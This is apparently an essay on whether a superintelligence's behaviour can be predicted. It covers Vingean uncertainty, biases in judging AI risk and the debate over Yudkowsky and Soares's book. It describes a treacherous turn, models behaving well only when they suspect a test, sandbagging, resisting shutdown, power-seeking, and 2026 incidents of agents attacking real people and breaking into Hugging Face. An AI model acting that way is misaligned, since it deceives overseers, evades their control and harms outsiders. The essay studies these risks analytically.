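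If you didn't know which program you were facing, you couldn't tell from the queen move, because you gave it a 1% chance from either. You would have to see what happened next. People who watch an AI system do something odd can be in the same position, unable to tell from the oddness alone whether the action is a blunder or part of a plan.

Anyone who builds a system smarter than themselves, including an AI that designs its own successor, has to decide whether to run it under Vingean uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says they need Vingean reflection, the ability to trust that the new system will apply its intelligence to their goals without predicting exactly what it will do. Standard decision theory is little help because it assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient designer could work out the system's actions in advance. Researchers have only limited models of this kind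 of trust. One produces the procrastination paradox, in which an agent that trusts its future self without good reason puts off a task forever, reasoning that it can always do the task later. Deep Blue's programmers had good reason for their trust because they had written the rule by which it chose its moves, but developers who train a modern AI model don't write such a rule.

### Rich domains and closed ones

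The argument fails for noughts and crosses because a careful child can already play it perfectly. According to Arbital, it should also fail in any domain that is simple enough and sufficiently closed that nothing outside the game can affect the result. The second condition is harder to meet than it looks. If a noughts-and-crosses program could reach the internet, it might pay somebody to disrupt the match. It would then be acting in the real world, which is far more complicated than the game.

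Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* deals with agents whose possible strategies no human could fully survey. An agent is strongly uncontainable if its strategies rely on facts that people don't know, so that they wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. An 11th-century householder who wanted a cooler home would have understood a plan to run cold river water over the walls, but could have studied a drawing of an air conditioner for years without seeing why it would work.

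Strong uncontainability is most likely in rich domains, which have many possibilities that nobody has mapped. In human psychology, for example, people keep finding surprising ways to influence each other. Chemistry is much better understood, and we can be confident that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, whoever designs it. Those who expect uncontainability nearly everywhere argue that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated what people in the 20th would be able to do, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. This argument seems persuasive for psychology and biology, where surprises are still common, but less so for well-understood areas like the chemistry of lead.

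An agent can also be uncontainable without being smarter than people. It may just search among options that people are bad at thinking about. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about programs finding bizarre solutions are of this kind, so a surprising solution is weak evidence of superior intelligence.

### An opponent that models its predictor

Deep Blue's moves surprise people because they are good, not because it chooses them to be surprising. But an opponent who knows about a forecast can deliberately act against it. Suppose the guards at a museum expect a thief to come through the back door, and wait for him there. If the thief can work out what they expect, he will use a window, and the forecast will fail because he could follow the guards' reasoning.

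The extreme case is a program that receives a prediction of its own behaviour and does the opposite. No predictor, however intelligent, can correctly tell such a program what it is about to do, even if the program is only a few lines long. The program needs access to the prediction, so keeping the prediction secret solves the problem unless the program can reconstruct it by simulating the predictor.

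A contest of this kind depends on which side can model the other. *More on predicting agents* illustrates this with an agent that chooses its actions by a polynomial, a formula made of powers of x such as 2x³ + x. The predictor watches the agent and tries to fit a polynomial to its actions. If the predictor can use higher powers than the agent does, it can in principle learn to predict the agent perfectly. If it is limited to lower powers, it will usually make some errors. The predictor also has to finish its forecast before the event for the forecast to be useful.

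Prediction can fail even between equally capable agents. The economists Foster and Young, whom *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes, proved that in some strategic situations perfectly rational agents can't learn to predict each other's behavior just by observing it.

An agent can also make itself unpredictable by acting at random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time gives an opponent nothing to exploit. Even a weak player who chooses by rolling a die will break even on average against anyone, including a superintelligence. Similarly, guards who pick their patrol routes at random give a thief no pattern to study, though a real building offers many more options than the game does. But randomness is a poor strategy for most purposes. A chess player who chose every move at random, as RandomBlue does, would play badly.

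If an opponent hides its moves, its actions are harder to predict, but if it hides its goal, that can ruin predictions of the outcome too. Deep Blue could not hide that it was playing to win, whereas a hostile superintelligence might have good reason to hide its goal.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, applied this reasoning to the fate of humanity in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish easy calls from hard calls. In a review of the book, Adler explains that hard calls concern paths, which small changes in the world can alter completely. Easy calls concern endpoints that a system will reach by almost any path. The book's example is an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which will melt even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be in ten minutes.

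According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to predict that people would by default lose control of a superintelligence, with consequences severe enough to threaten human survival. They don't claim to know when someone will build one, what methods will produce it or what steps it would take against people, which are harder to predict.

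Some scientific work supports the idea that the whole can be easier to predict than the parts. Yampolskiy quotes research by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some are so irregular that the only way to find their exact future state is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that simpler automata could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems without the small details.

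But the ice cube and the chess game are predictable for different reasons. Ice melts in hot water because nearly all the ways the molecules could move lead to melting, and nothing has to steer them. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar point about coins. Nobody can predict a single toss, but 1,000 tosses of a fair coin will produce between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time. A coin has no intelligence, so unpredictable steps that lead to a predictable outcome are not a sign of an intelligent agent.

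With coins, however, the probabilities for single tosses are enough to calculate the total, while the probabilities for Deep Blue's single moves give the wrong answer unless you also account for what the program is trying to do. Steered outcomes are also harder to disrupt. A taxi driver will find another way to the airport if you close a road, but ice in a glass won't melt if you move it into a freezer. Steering doesn't need much intelligence, since a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C even when nobody predicted the weather.

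Yudkowsky and Soares need two kinds of reasoning. They compare a superintelligence to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, to argue that it would achieve its aims. They can't use the comparison to predict what those aims would be. Their argument about aims is closer to another prediction they call easy, that your next lottery ticket won't win. They think training could leave a system with any of a vast number of aims, very few of which would be good for people. Someone can accept the argument about Stockfish and reject the one about aims.

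Quirk takes roughly this position in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, another review of the book. He agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to, or that it wouldn't serve its creators. He also objects that comparisons with physics suggest the kind of confidence that only natural laws warrant. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that easy calls can fail. When Vesna Vulović's airliner broke up in mid-air in 1972, almost anyone would have predicted that she, a flight attendant on board, would die, but she survived.

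### Knowing the goal and the strength

Critics say this argument contradicts itself, because a superintelligence is supposed to be too clever for anyone to foresee what it will do, yet Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that it would kill everyone. Some critics add that such a theory is unfalsifiable. On the book's website, *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* answers the charge of contradiction with the example of a chess match against Stockfish 17, in which the moves are hard to predict but the winner is easy to predict. RandomBlue makes the same point more rigorously. This reply shows that the two beliefs are consistent, but not that they are true.

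A more serious objection is that we might not know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, or whether it is the stronger player. In chess, we know the goal from the rules and the players' relative strength from thousands of recorded games.

Yampolskiy quotes a comment by Bostrom on Vinge's essay. Bostrom thought people could predict a good deal about the world after the singularity, but much of his method depends on knowing what a superintelligence values, so that we can say what kind of world it will push towards. Without that knowledge, we have a list of possible worlds and no way to choose between them.

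A system's past behaviour is evidence of its goal, but may not show what it will do when its situation changes. If everything a trading program does raises its owner's profits, profit is a reasonable guess at its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example in which two different internal models of the world fit an AI's observed behaviour exactly. When someone intervenes to change the situation, the best decision under one model is the opposite of the best decision under the other. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, and at most might be able to rule out some decisions as clearly worse than others. Goals can be hidden in the same way. A warehouse robot that always stops for people might be avoiding injuries, or it might be avoiding the shutdown that follows each collision. Its record looks the same in both cases until somebody disables the shutdown.

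Arbital replies that some predictions don't require knowledge of the goal. If we found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. This is the intuition behind instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many different goals. With this kind of reasoning, we can predict more about what an agent is likely to want along the way than about where it will stop.

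Someone also has to show how strong a given system is. A superintelligence outperforms large groups of experts by definition, but that doesn't establish that the system meets the definition. Chess programs get their ratings from thousands of games, and losing those games does no harm. People can't measure a superintelligence's ability to take over the world in the same way. Chess also normally starts with equal armies, so we can learn little from it about a contest in which one side begins with far more resources.

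A stronger player may also have blind spots. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* recounts how a chess engine recommended a line of play for its extra pieces, although it led to a draw. The engine detected the draw only as people went through the moves one by one. But the author's main point is that Stockfish would still crush any human player. A weakness helps the weaker side only if that side can find it and steer the game towards it. So the forecast that a superintelligence would get its way holds only if the superintelligence is stronger in the fields that decide the contest.

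### How much of AlphaZero experts can follow

In 2017, Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself chess in less than a day, without studying any human games, and then beat the chess engine Stockfish. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* uses AlphaZero to argue that superhuman play can be surprisingly familiar. The program rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. DeepMind's researchers found that its network calculates some of the same quantities as human players, such as which side has more valuable pieces, along with many that they couldn't interpret. Experts can follow most of its moves, and many of the others make sense once they have played out a few variations. AlphaZero found no secret shortcut to victory. The post therefore predicts that a superintelligence's advice on making paperclips would resemble a good management consultant's,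 with sensible suggestions on equipment, metals and factory locations.

But following a move is much easier than predicting it. The post counts a move as comprehensible if an expert can explain why it is one of the best candidates, even if the expert can't say why AlphaZero preferred it to another. Even if an expert could narrow every move down to three equally likely candidates, the chance of predicting 40 moves in a row would be about one in 12 quintillion. An expert who could follow the moves would also still lose. The same author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

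Chess may also be an unusually favourable case, because it has fixed rules and people had studied it for centuries before computers could play it. According to replies to the post, the situation looks different in go, a board game with many more possible moves. One commenter suggests comparing games by how rich their strategies are. We can predict a perfect player of noughts and crosses and follow most of what AlphaZero does in chess, but the best go programs are harder to follow, and the real world is far richer than go. Three games are not much to extrapolate from, and richness isn't all that matters, since people understand some parts of the real world, such as power generation, very well.

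AlphaZero's record is better evidence against strong uncontainability than against Vinge's principle. Chess experts can usually recognise a good move, whereas the 11th-century householder could not understand the air conditioner. Defenders might recognise a superintelligence's plan from its early steps in fields that people understand well. But they would also need time to respond, and experts often understand AlphaZero's strangest moves only after working through the moves that follow.

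## Why intuition and evidence from today's systems can mislead

Because no superintelligence exists, people judge the threat partly by what feels plausible and partly by how present AI systems behave. Psychologists have measured several ways in which the feeling of plausibility misleads people. AI researchers disagree about how much people can infer about superintelligence from present systems, and the dispute became more concrete in 2026, when AI agents began to misbehave outside their test environments.

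### Birds, bank tellers and famous names

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. Critics objected that the questionnaire also gave each number as a share of all the birds. Even the largest share was only about 2%, so someone who thought in percentages had little reason to offer more.

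This effect, called scope insensitivity, implies that a disaster that kills eight billion people will upset us hardly more than one that kills eight million. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that it leads people to undervalue preventing extinction. But it can also make people overreact to small events, so an AI accident that hurts a few dozen people may cause nearly as much dread as a threat to everyone. The bird study concerns how much an outcome matters to people, so it gives no reason to think they misjudge its probability.

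People can judge a detailed scenario more likely than one of its parts, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a study in which 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more likely than the first. Professionals made the same mistake at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second's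 was 0.47%. The second scenario seemed more likely because the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

Stories of AI takeover are open to this error. One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for example, is a fictional account of an AI called Sable. If such a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 35% chance. A reader who finds every step plausible will probably estimate a much higher chance. Reassuring stories also depend on several steps, though people seldom count them. For example, the developers must notice the fault and admit it, the repair must work, and no competitor can release the faulty version anyway.

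Showing that one story of an AI takeover is unlikely doesn't show that a takeover is unlikely, because there may be many other ways it could happen. In 1973, the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel tested how people judge combined odds by offering them bets on marbles drawn from bags, with each marble put back before the next draw. One bet paid out for drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance. Another paid out for drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. Most people preferred the 48% bet to a plain 50% bet, and the 50% bet to the 52% one. People overrate the chance that every step will succeed and underrate the chance that at least one of several attempts will. They will therefore tend to overrate any particular plan for taking over the world and underrate the chance that some plan works.

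Tversky and Kahneman had also shown, in 1973, that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which they called availability. They played recordings of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and in others the famous names were men's. Of the 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought there were more names of the sex with the famous names. Availability should make people complacent about superintelligence because nobody has experienced one, though the films almost everyone remembers may counteract this. Public fear should rise faster than is justified after a run of real incidents and fall too far after a quiet year.

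Knowing about these errors doesn't tell people whether to raise or lower their estimate of the risk. A believer may be falling for a vivid story while a sceptic is failing to imagine an unprecedented event. Experts make these errors too, including those who estimate the probability of catastrophe. Asking for counts instead of probabilities helps a little. Far fewer people get the Linda problem wrong when asked how many of 100 women fitting her description are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

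### Machines with human faces

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, who chased, fought and hid. If people can see a moving triangle as a bully, they will almost certainly assume that a program that talks has a mind like their own.

Anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that aren't human, can make a machine seem more dangerous or less dangerous than it is. People who expect an AI to resent its servitude are imagining how they would feel. So are people who expect it to be grateful to its makers, or to realise as it gets cleverer that killing is wrong. Yudkowsky gives the example of old science-fiction magazine covers that showed tentacled monsters carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists had assumed, presumably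 without thinking about it, that an alien would find human women attractive.

The comparison with people still has some value, because language models learn from an enormous quantity of human writing and probably pick up some human habits from it. One of the main disputes between Yudkowsky's side and its critics is how many of these habits the models pick up and how deep they go.

Fiction also distorts expectations, because writers choose events that make good stories. An AI that reliably does its job is dull to read about, so fictional machines turn on their makers far too often. They also explain their plans, overlook the hero and leave their off switch within reach, because a quick, quiet victory would end the story too soon. People whose expectations come from films will therefore overestimate both the chance that an AI rebels and the chance that humans defeat it.

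People can also easily mistake "I can't picture it" for "it won't happen". In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Students thought they were more likely to catch it after imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely after trying to imagine symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. How easily they could imagine the symptoms had nothing to do with the risk. The physicist Ernest Rutherford was more understandably mistaken when he dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read about the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards.

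An outcome isn't likely just because people can't imagine how it would happen. Nobody can picture a working perpetual-motion machine, for example, and none exists. Given Vingean uncertainty, people would probably fail to foresee a superintelligence's winning plan if it had one, and they would certainly fail if it had none. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence that no such plan exists, and most of the case has to rest on something else.

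### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's 2014 book gives a reason why the record of real AI systems, which seems a better guide than imagination, could mislead people when they relied on it most. Suppose a misaligned system knows that its developers will retrain it or switch it off if it reveals its aims. Its best strategy is to cooperate until it is strong enough that they can't stop it, and then to act on those aims. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, a change in the system's behavior without any change in its goals.

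He imagines the years before it, when early systems have accidents that become rarer as the systems get smarter. People conclude, with plenty of supporting data, that smarter AI is safer AI. The rule holds for every system they have tested because none of those systems could have won a conflict with humans.

A turn could also happen without any deception. In another of Bostrom's examples, a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While its abilities are modest, the best way to do this is to behave as the sponsor wants. If it became far more capable, it might find that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, in whatever sense that word applies, but was not evidence of how it would act once it had more options.

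The deceptive version requires more of the system. It must care enough about distant results to wait for them, know that people are watching, and judge its own strength correctly. A system that overrated its strength would act too soon and get caught. So if these traits develop gradually and unevenly, developers should see some clumsy, failed attempts before one succeeds, but if the traits arrive together, there may be no such warning.

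### When a model suspects a test

Developers test how a model behaves by putting it in invented situations where it could misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and checked whether they would sabotage safety research. In a later round of such tests, UK AISI found no model that began sabotage unprompted. When testers gave models an act of sabotage already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

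Those results are fairly reassuring if the models took the situations to be real, but often they may not have. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Similarly, an employee who suspects that a customer is a company inspector will be polite whether or not politeness comes naturally, so the inspector learns little about how the employee usually behaves.

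Passing tests is much weaker evidence that a system is safe if misaligned systems can recognise the tests. Suppose that one system in ten is misaligned, and that a misaligned system fails half of all tests when it can't tell it is being tested. If a system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 10% to about one in 9,000. Now suppose that a misaligned system recognises 96% of the tests and passes all of those. It fails only 2% of tests overall, and after ten passes the chance that it is misaligned is still about 8%. A hundred passes would reduce that to 1.5%, and even this figure is optimistic, since a system that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it.

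AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well because it thought it was being tested. A model can consider that possibility without being convinced of it, and a perfectly honest model might notice that a scenario looks artificial. The suspicion matters if it changes what the model does. Anthropic's auditors looked for such changes with tools that read a model's internal states. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that the auditors connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic said almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

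In experiments reported by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, 2025). This is what one would expect if some good behaviour depended on the model believing it was being observed. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to become harder to detect, because more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have recognised a test.

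Bad behaviour can be important evidence even when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to tamper with software to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count misconduct as important evidence even if the model believed that no real people were involved. This seems right, since a system that can't reliably tell a test from the real world could harm real people while believing it is in a test.

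### Safe because it can't, or because it won't

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. It argued in part that experience with earlier models made severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. It also acknowledged as limitations that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models' awareness of tests might be more common than the company believed.

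METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

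Visitors can safely hold a month-old tiger because its teeth are small, but nobody would use the cub's clean record to argue for letting them hold the adult. Similarly, an argument that an AI system couldn't do serious harm can be excellent evidence about today's system, but it gets weaker with every gain in capability. Only an argument that the system wouldn't do harm could carry over to a superintelligence, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that argument the weakest.

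The remaining margin may be narrow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The philosopher Gus Skorburg doubts that an AI takeover is close. In *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026), he argues that the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably protects people for now, but won't last forever.

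A model's abilities can also be hard to establish. Some models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous skills, a practice called sandbagging. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* lists this among the ways models can appear less dangerous than they are. A low test score therefore doesn't prove that a model can't do something.

### One attempt

Engineers make most technologies safe by learning from their failures. Cars crashed, investigators found out why, and the next cars had better brakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method will not work for superintelligence, because at some point developers will run the first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and from then on a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers must therefore create alignment methods using systems that couldn't take over, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that these methods "need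 to work after the gap, on the first try," meaning on the first system that could.

The argument applies even without a treacherous turn. A perfectly candid system with slightly wrong goals would pose the same problem, because the developers would discover the error only when it was too late to correct. The argument also holds even if developers can test their systems first. Engineers test space probes exhaustively on the ground, and many probes work, but nobody can send a mechanic after one that fails, and the conditions that matter most exist only in space.

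The strength of the argument depends on how much the first system able to take over differs from those before it. If it is only slightly stronger than one that developers have studied for a year, and would succeed only with luck, lessons from its predecessor will mostly apply, but they may not if it is far stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares also write about "the AI" as though there were only one, but developers might run many systems at once and use some to guard against the others.

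### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

The fullest attack on this reasoning comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They concede that nobody can demand direct evidence of a hostile superintelligence, but they ask for a theory that makes predictions about systems people can examine. They think Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables instead. Yudkowsky and Soares had not predicted that chatbots would be friendly, and they later explained that friendliness proves little because training rewards it. Barnett and colleagues say a theory that fits friendly and unfriendly chatbots equally well is closer to theology than to science.

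They compare suspecting AI systems of hidden motives to suspecting a colleague of poisoning the home-made cookies they bring to the office. One could argue that most possible motives for sharing cookies are not generous, but nobody should believe the cookies are poisoned without specific evidence. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that training never covered, and hardly ever catch one planning to kill someone.

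Yudkowsky and Soares cite models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding or flattered users into delusion, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". They regard these cases as signs of alien drives. But people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Grok named itself after a person. Barnett and colleagues conclude that the cases support a theory of human drives at least as well as one of alien drives, and that such behaviour is rare.

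They also reject the comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody could have predicted ice cream from natural selection, which "trained" humans only to pass on genes. But evolution acts on the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, adjusts every connection in the network directly. Gradient descent is therefore more like a child's upbringing than like evolution. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this respect you do get what you train for.

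They answer the single-attempt argument by saying that there is no sharp line between before and after. Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to just switch off, yet it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time at a similar level of power, during which people can see problems and correct them. Developers are already doing this. OpenAI's models became far more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as the company released them, watched what went wrong and patched it, without anyone having to solve alignment first.

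In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think that the events of 2026 support this. In the worst of them, hundreds of OpenAI agents reached the internet during an evaluation and broke into the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that rogue behaviour became obvious, and caused a fierce public reaction, while the agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. But iteration makes a technology safer only if someone fixes the problems it reveals, and they admit they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

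### Replies, and what would settle it

The complaint about missing premises is the easiest to answer. A few months before the essay, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky and Soares co-authored, set out the case as a short list of claims that can be disputed separately: AI won't stop at human level, a superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and wrong goals would be lethal. It also mentions that within a year AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals at go to never losing to the strongest. If other abilities grew like that, the Microsoft stage could be very short.

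A writer who signs as S.K. answered the essay paragraph by paragraph on the forum LessWrong. S.K. argues that no existing model could survive without people, let alone defeat them, so a model with terrible aims would gain nothing by attempting murder now. Both sides should therefore expect to see no plots. S.K. also finds some habits that do look alien, such as the fixation on spirals that several chatbots have developed, and notes that Grok's outburst followed an ordinary instruction from a company employee, not a deliberate attack. S.K. adds that human drives offer little reassurance, since ordinary Germans went along with Nazi atrocities in the 1940s.

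The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know that very few colleagues are poisoners, and nobody has comparable statistics for artificial minds, least of all for ones whose training rewarded them for seeming kind. The point about gradient descent is stronger, since it greatly weakens the evolutionary analogy. But fine control over the network doesn't ensure the right goal if several goals would produce the same behaviour on all the training examples.

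GPT-1 is also an odd baseline for measuring obedience. It could barely hold a conversation, so much of the later improvement came from models learning to understand instructions. This improvement tells us less about whether a model will follow instructions it understands but has reason to ignore.

Optimists' claims about AI are hard to falsify too. As Cotra explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly refute. When a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or taught it to do well on benchmarks.

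More years of good behaviour from chatbots would therefore do little to settle the disagreement. A better test is to compare how a model behaves when it suspects it is being evaluated with how it behaves when it doesn't. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the difference should be small and should shrink as developers improve their methods, whereas if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it should persist or grow in more capable models. The results Hobbhahn reported support the pessimists on this point, though covert misbehaviour in a test is very different from a plan to kill everyone.

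Researchers can also check whether fixes last. If the optimistic view is right, a fix for cheating or deception should carry over to the next, stronger model and to situations the developers never tried. The pessimistic view predicts that the fault will return in a new form, or disappear only where the model can recognise a test. Another approach is for one team to train a hidden aim into a model and for other people to look for it without knowing what it is. If they keep finding such aims as models get stronger, iteration is working even against concealment. If their success rate falls, good behaviour from the strongest models will become weaker evidence of their aims.

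Only a system that concealed its aims perfectly, from its first day until it could win, would pass all of these tests. The charge of unfalsifiability is fair against a version of the theory that assumes such a system. A version in which concealment improves gradually predicts that weaker systems will try to deceive people and get caught. Some did in 2026, but Kapoor and Narayanan also expected early, visible failures. Both sides expect such failures to become rarer over the next few generations of models, but they disagree about whether this will be because developers have fixed the causes or because the models have got better at hiding the failures.

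## Harm from indifference, from conflicting aims and from malice

Concealment matters only if a system has harmful aims, and almost no developer would choose to give it any. Most people who expect such aims think they would arise by accident, and that the system would either be indifferent to people or have goals that conflict with theirs. Far fewer expect malice, which needs a different explanation.

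### Innocent tasks

Training rewards what developers can measure, which isn't always what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a program that was rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Programs can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. One that learned to open chests with keys also learned to seek out the keys, and in surroundings full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests.

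The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is asked to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks it has given everyone tumours, because that is the quickest way to run drug trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems that understand language are much less prone to this kind of error. But GPT-4o's answer mainly shows that it could recognise what people would object to, and a system can do that and still cut corners to finish a task.

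Small errors in a system's aims may be harmless. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to care so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept disempowering them in pursuit of its aims.

### Different goals, same means

Two claims from Bostrom's 2012 paper are supposed to explain why a system might accept that price. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence holds that many different final goals make the same means useful. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the premises of the argument that uses them, roughly as follows:

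1. An agent's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it has any particular final goal, such as human welfare.
2. Developers will find it hard to be confident, before they release an agent, that they have given it the goals they wanted.
3. Agents with most final goals tend to seek power, because power helps them achieve those goals.
4. A superhuman agent that sought power would put humanity in danger of catastrophe.

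If all four are true, building such an agent is very risky even if nobody wants it to do harm. The agent might turn out indifferent or hostile.

The first premise relies on a narrow sense of "intelligence" that leaves out judgement about what is worth wanting. Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently rational agent would recognise moral truths and act on them. Even if they are wrong, the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Gallow notes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have a goal drawn at random from all possible goals.

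The third premise has an obvious appeal. Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch the coffee has a reason to stay switched on, and so does Bostrom's pi calculator. Bostrom also lists resources, better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals as means that are useful for many different goals.

But agents don't pursue everything that would be useful to them. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take time and he would probably fail. If a machine's only goal is to bring you milk from the shop as soon as possible, taking over the world first would make you wait longer. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't always obliterate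 their competitors, perhaps because they put some value on their competitors' people.

So the third premise has to be that agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad thinks the argument needs this much stronger claim and that its defenders have failed to establish it.

### Counting rewards

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either switch itself off or enter a room with three places, and that it stays permanently wherever it ends up. The four endings carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, in an unknown order. In 18 of the 24 possible assignments, the reward of 4 is in the room. The agent therefore does best by staying on in three-quarters of the cases, because three of the four endings leave it on.

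Their theorems cover far more complicated environments. Roughly, suppose one action leads to every kind of future that another does, and perhaps to some others. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have. Positions with more options usually have more power. They conjectured that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

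Thorstad accepts the theorems but objects that only the conjecture would support fears of catastrophe. An agent can avoid being switched off without trying to rule anyone, and one that becomes better able to achieve its goals might use that ability for something good, such as saving whales.

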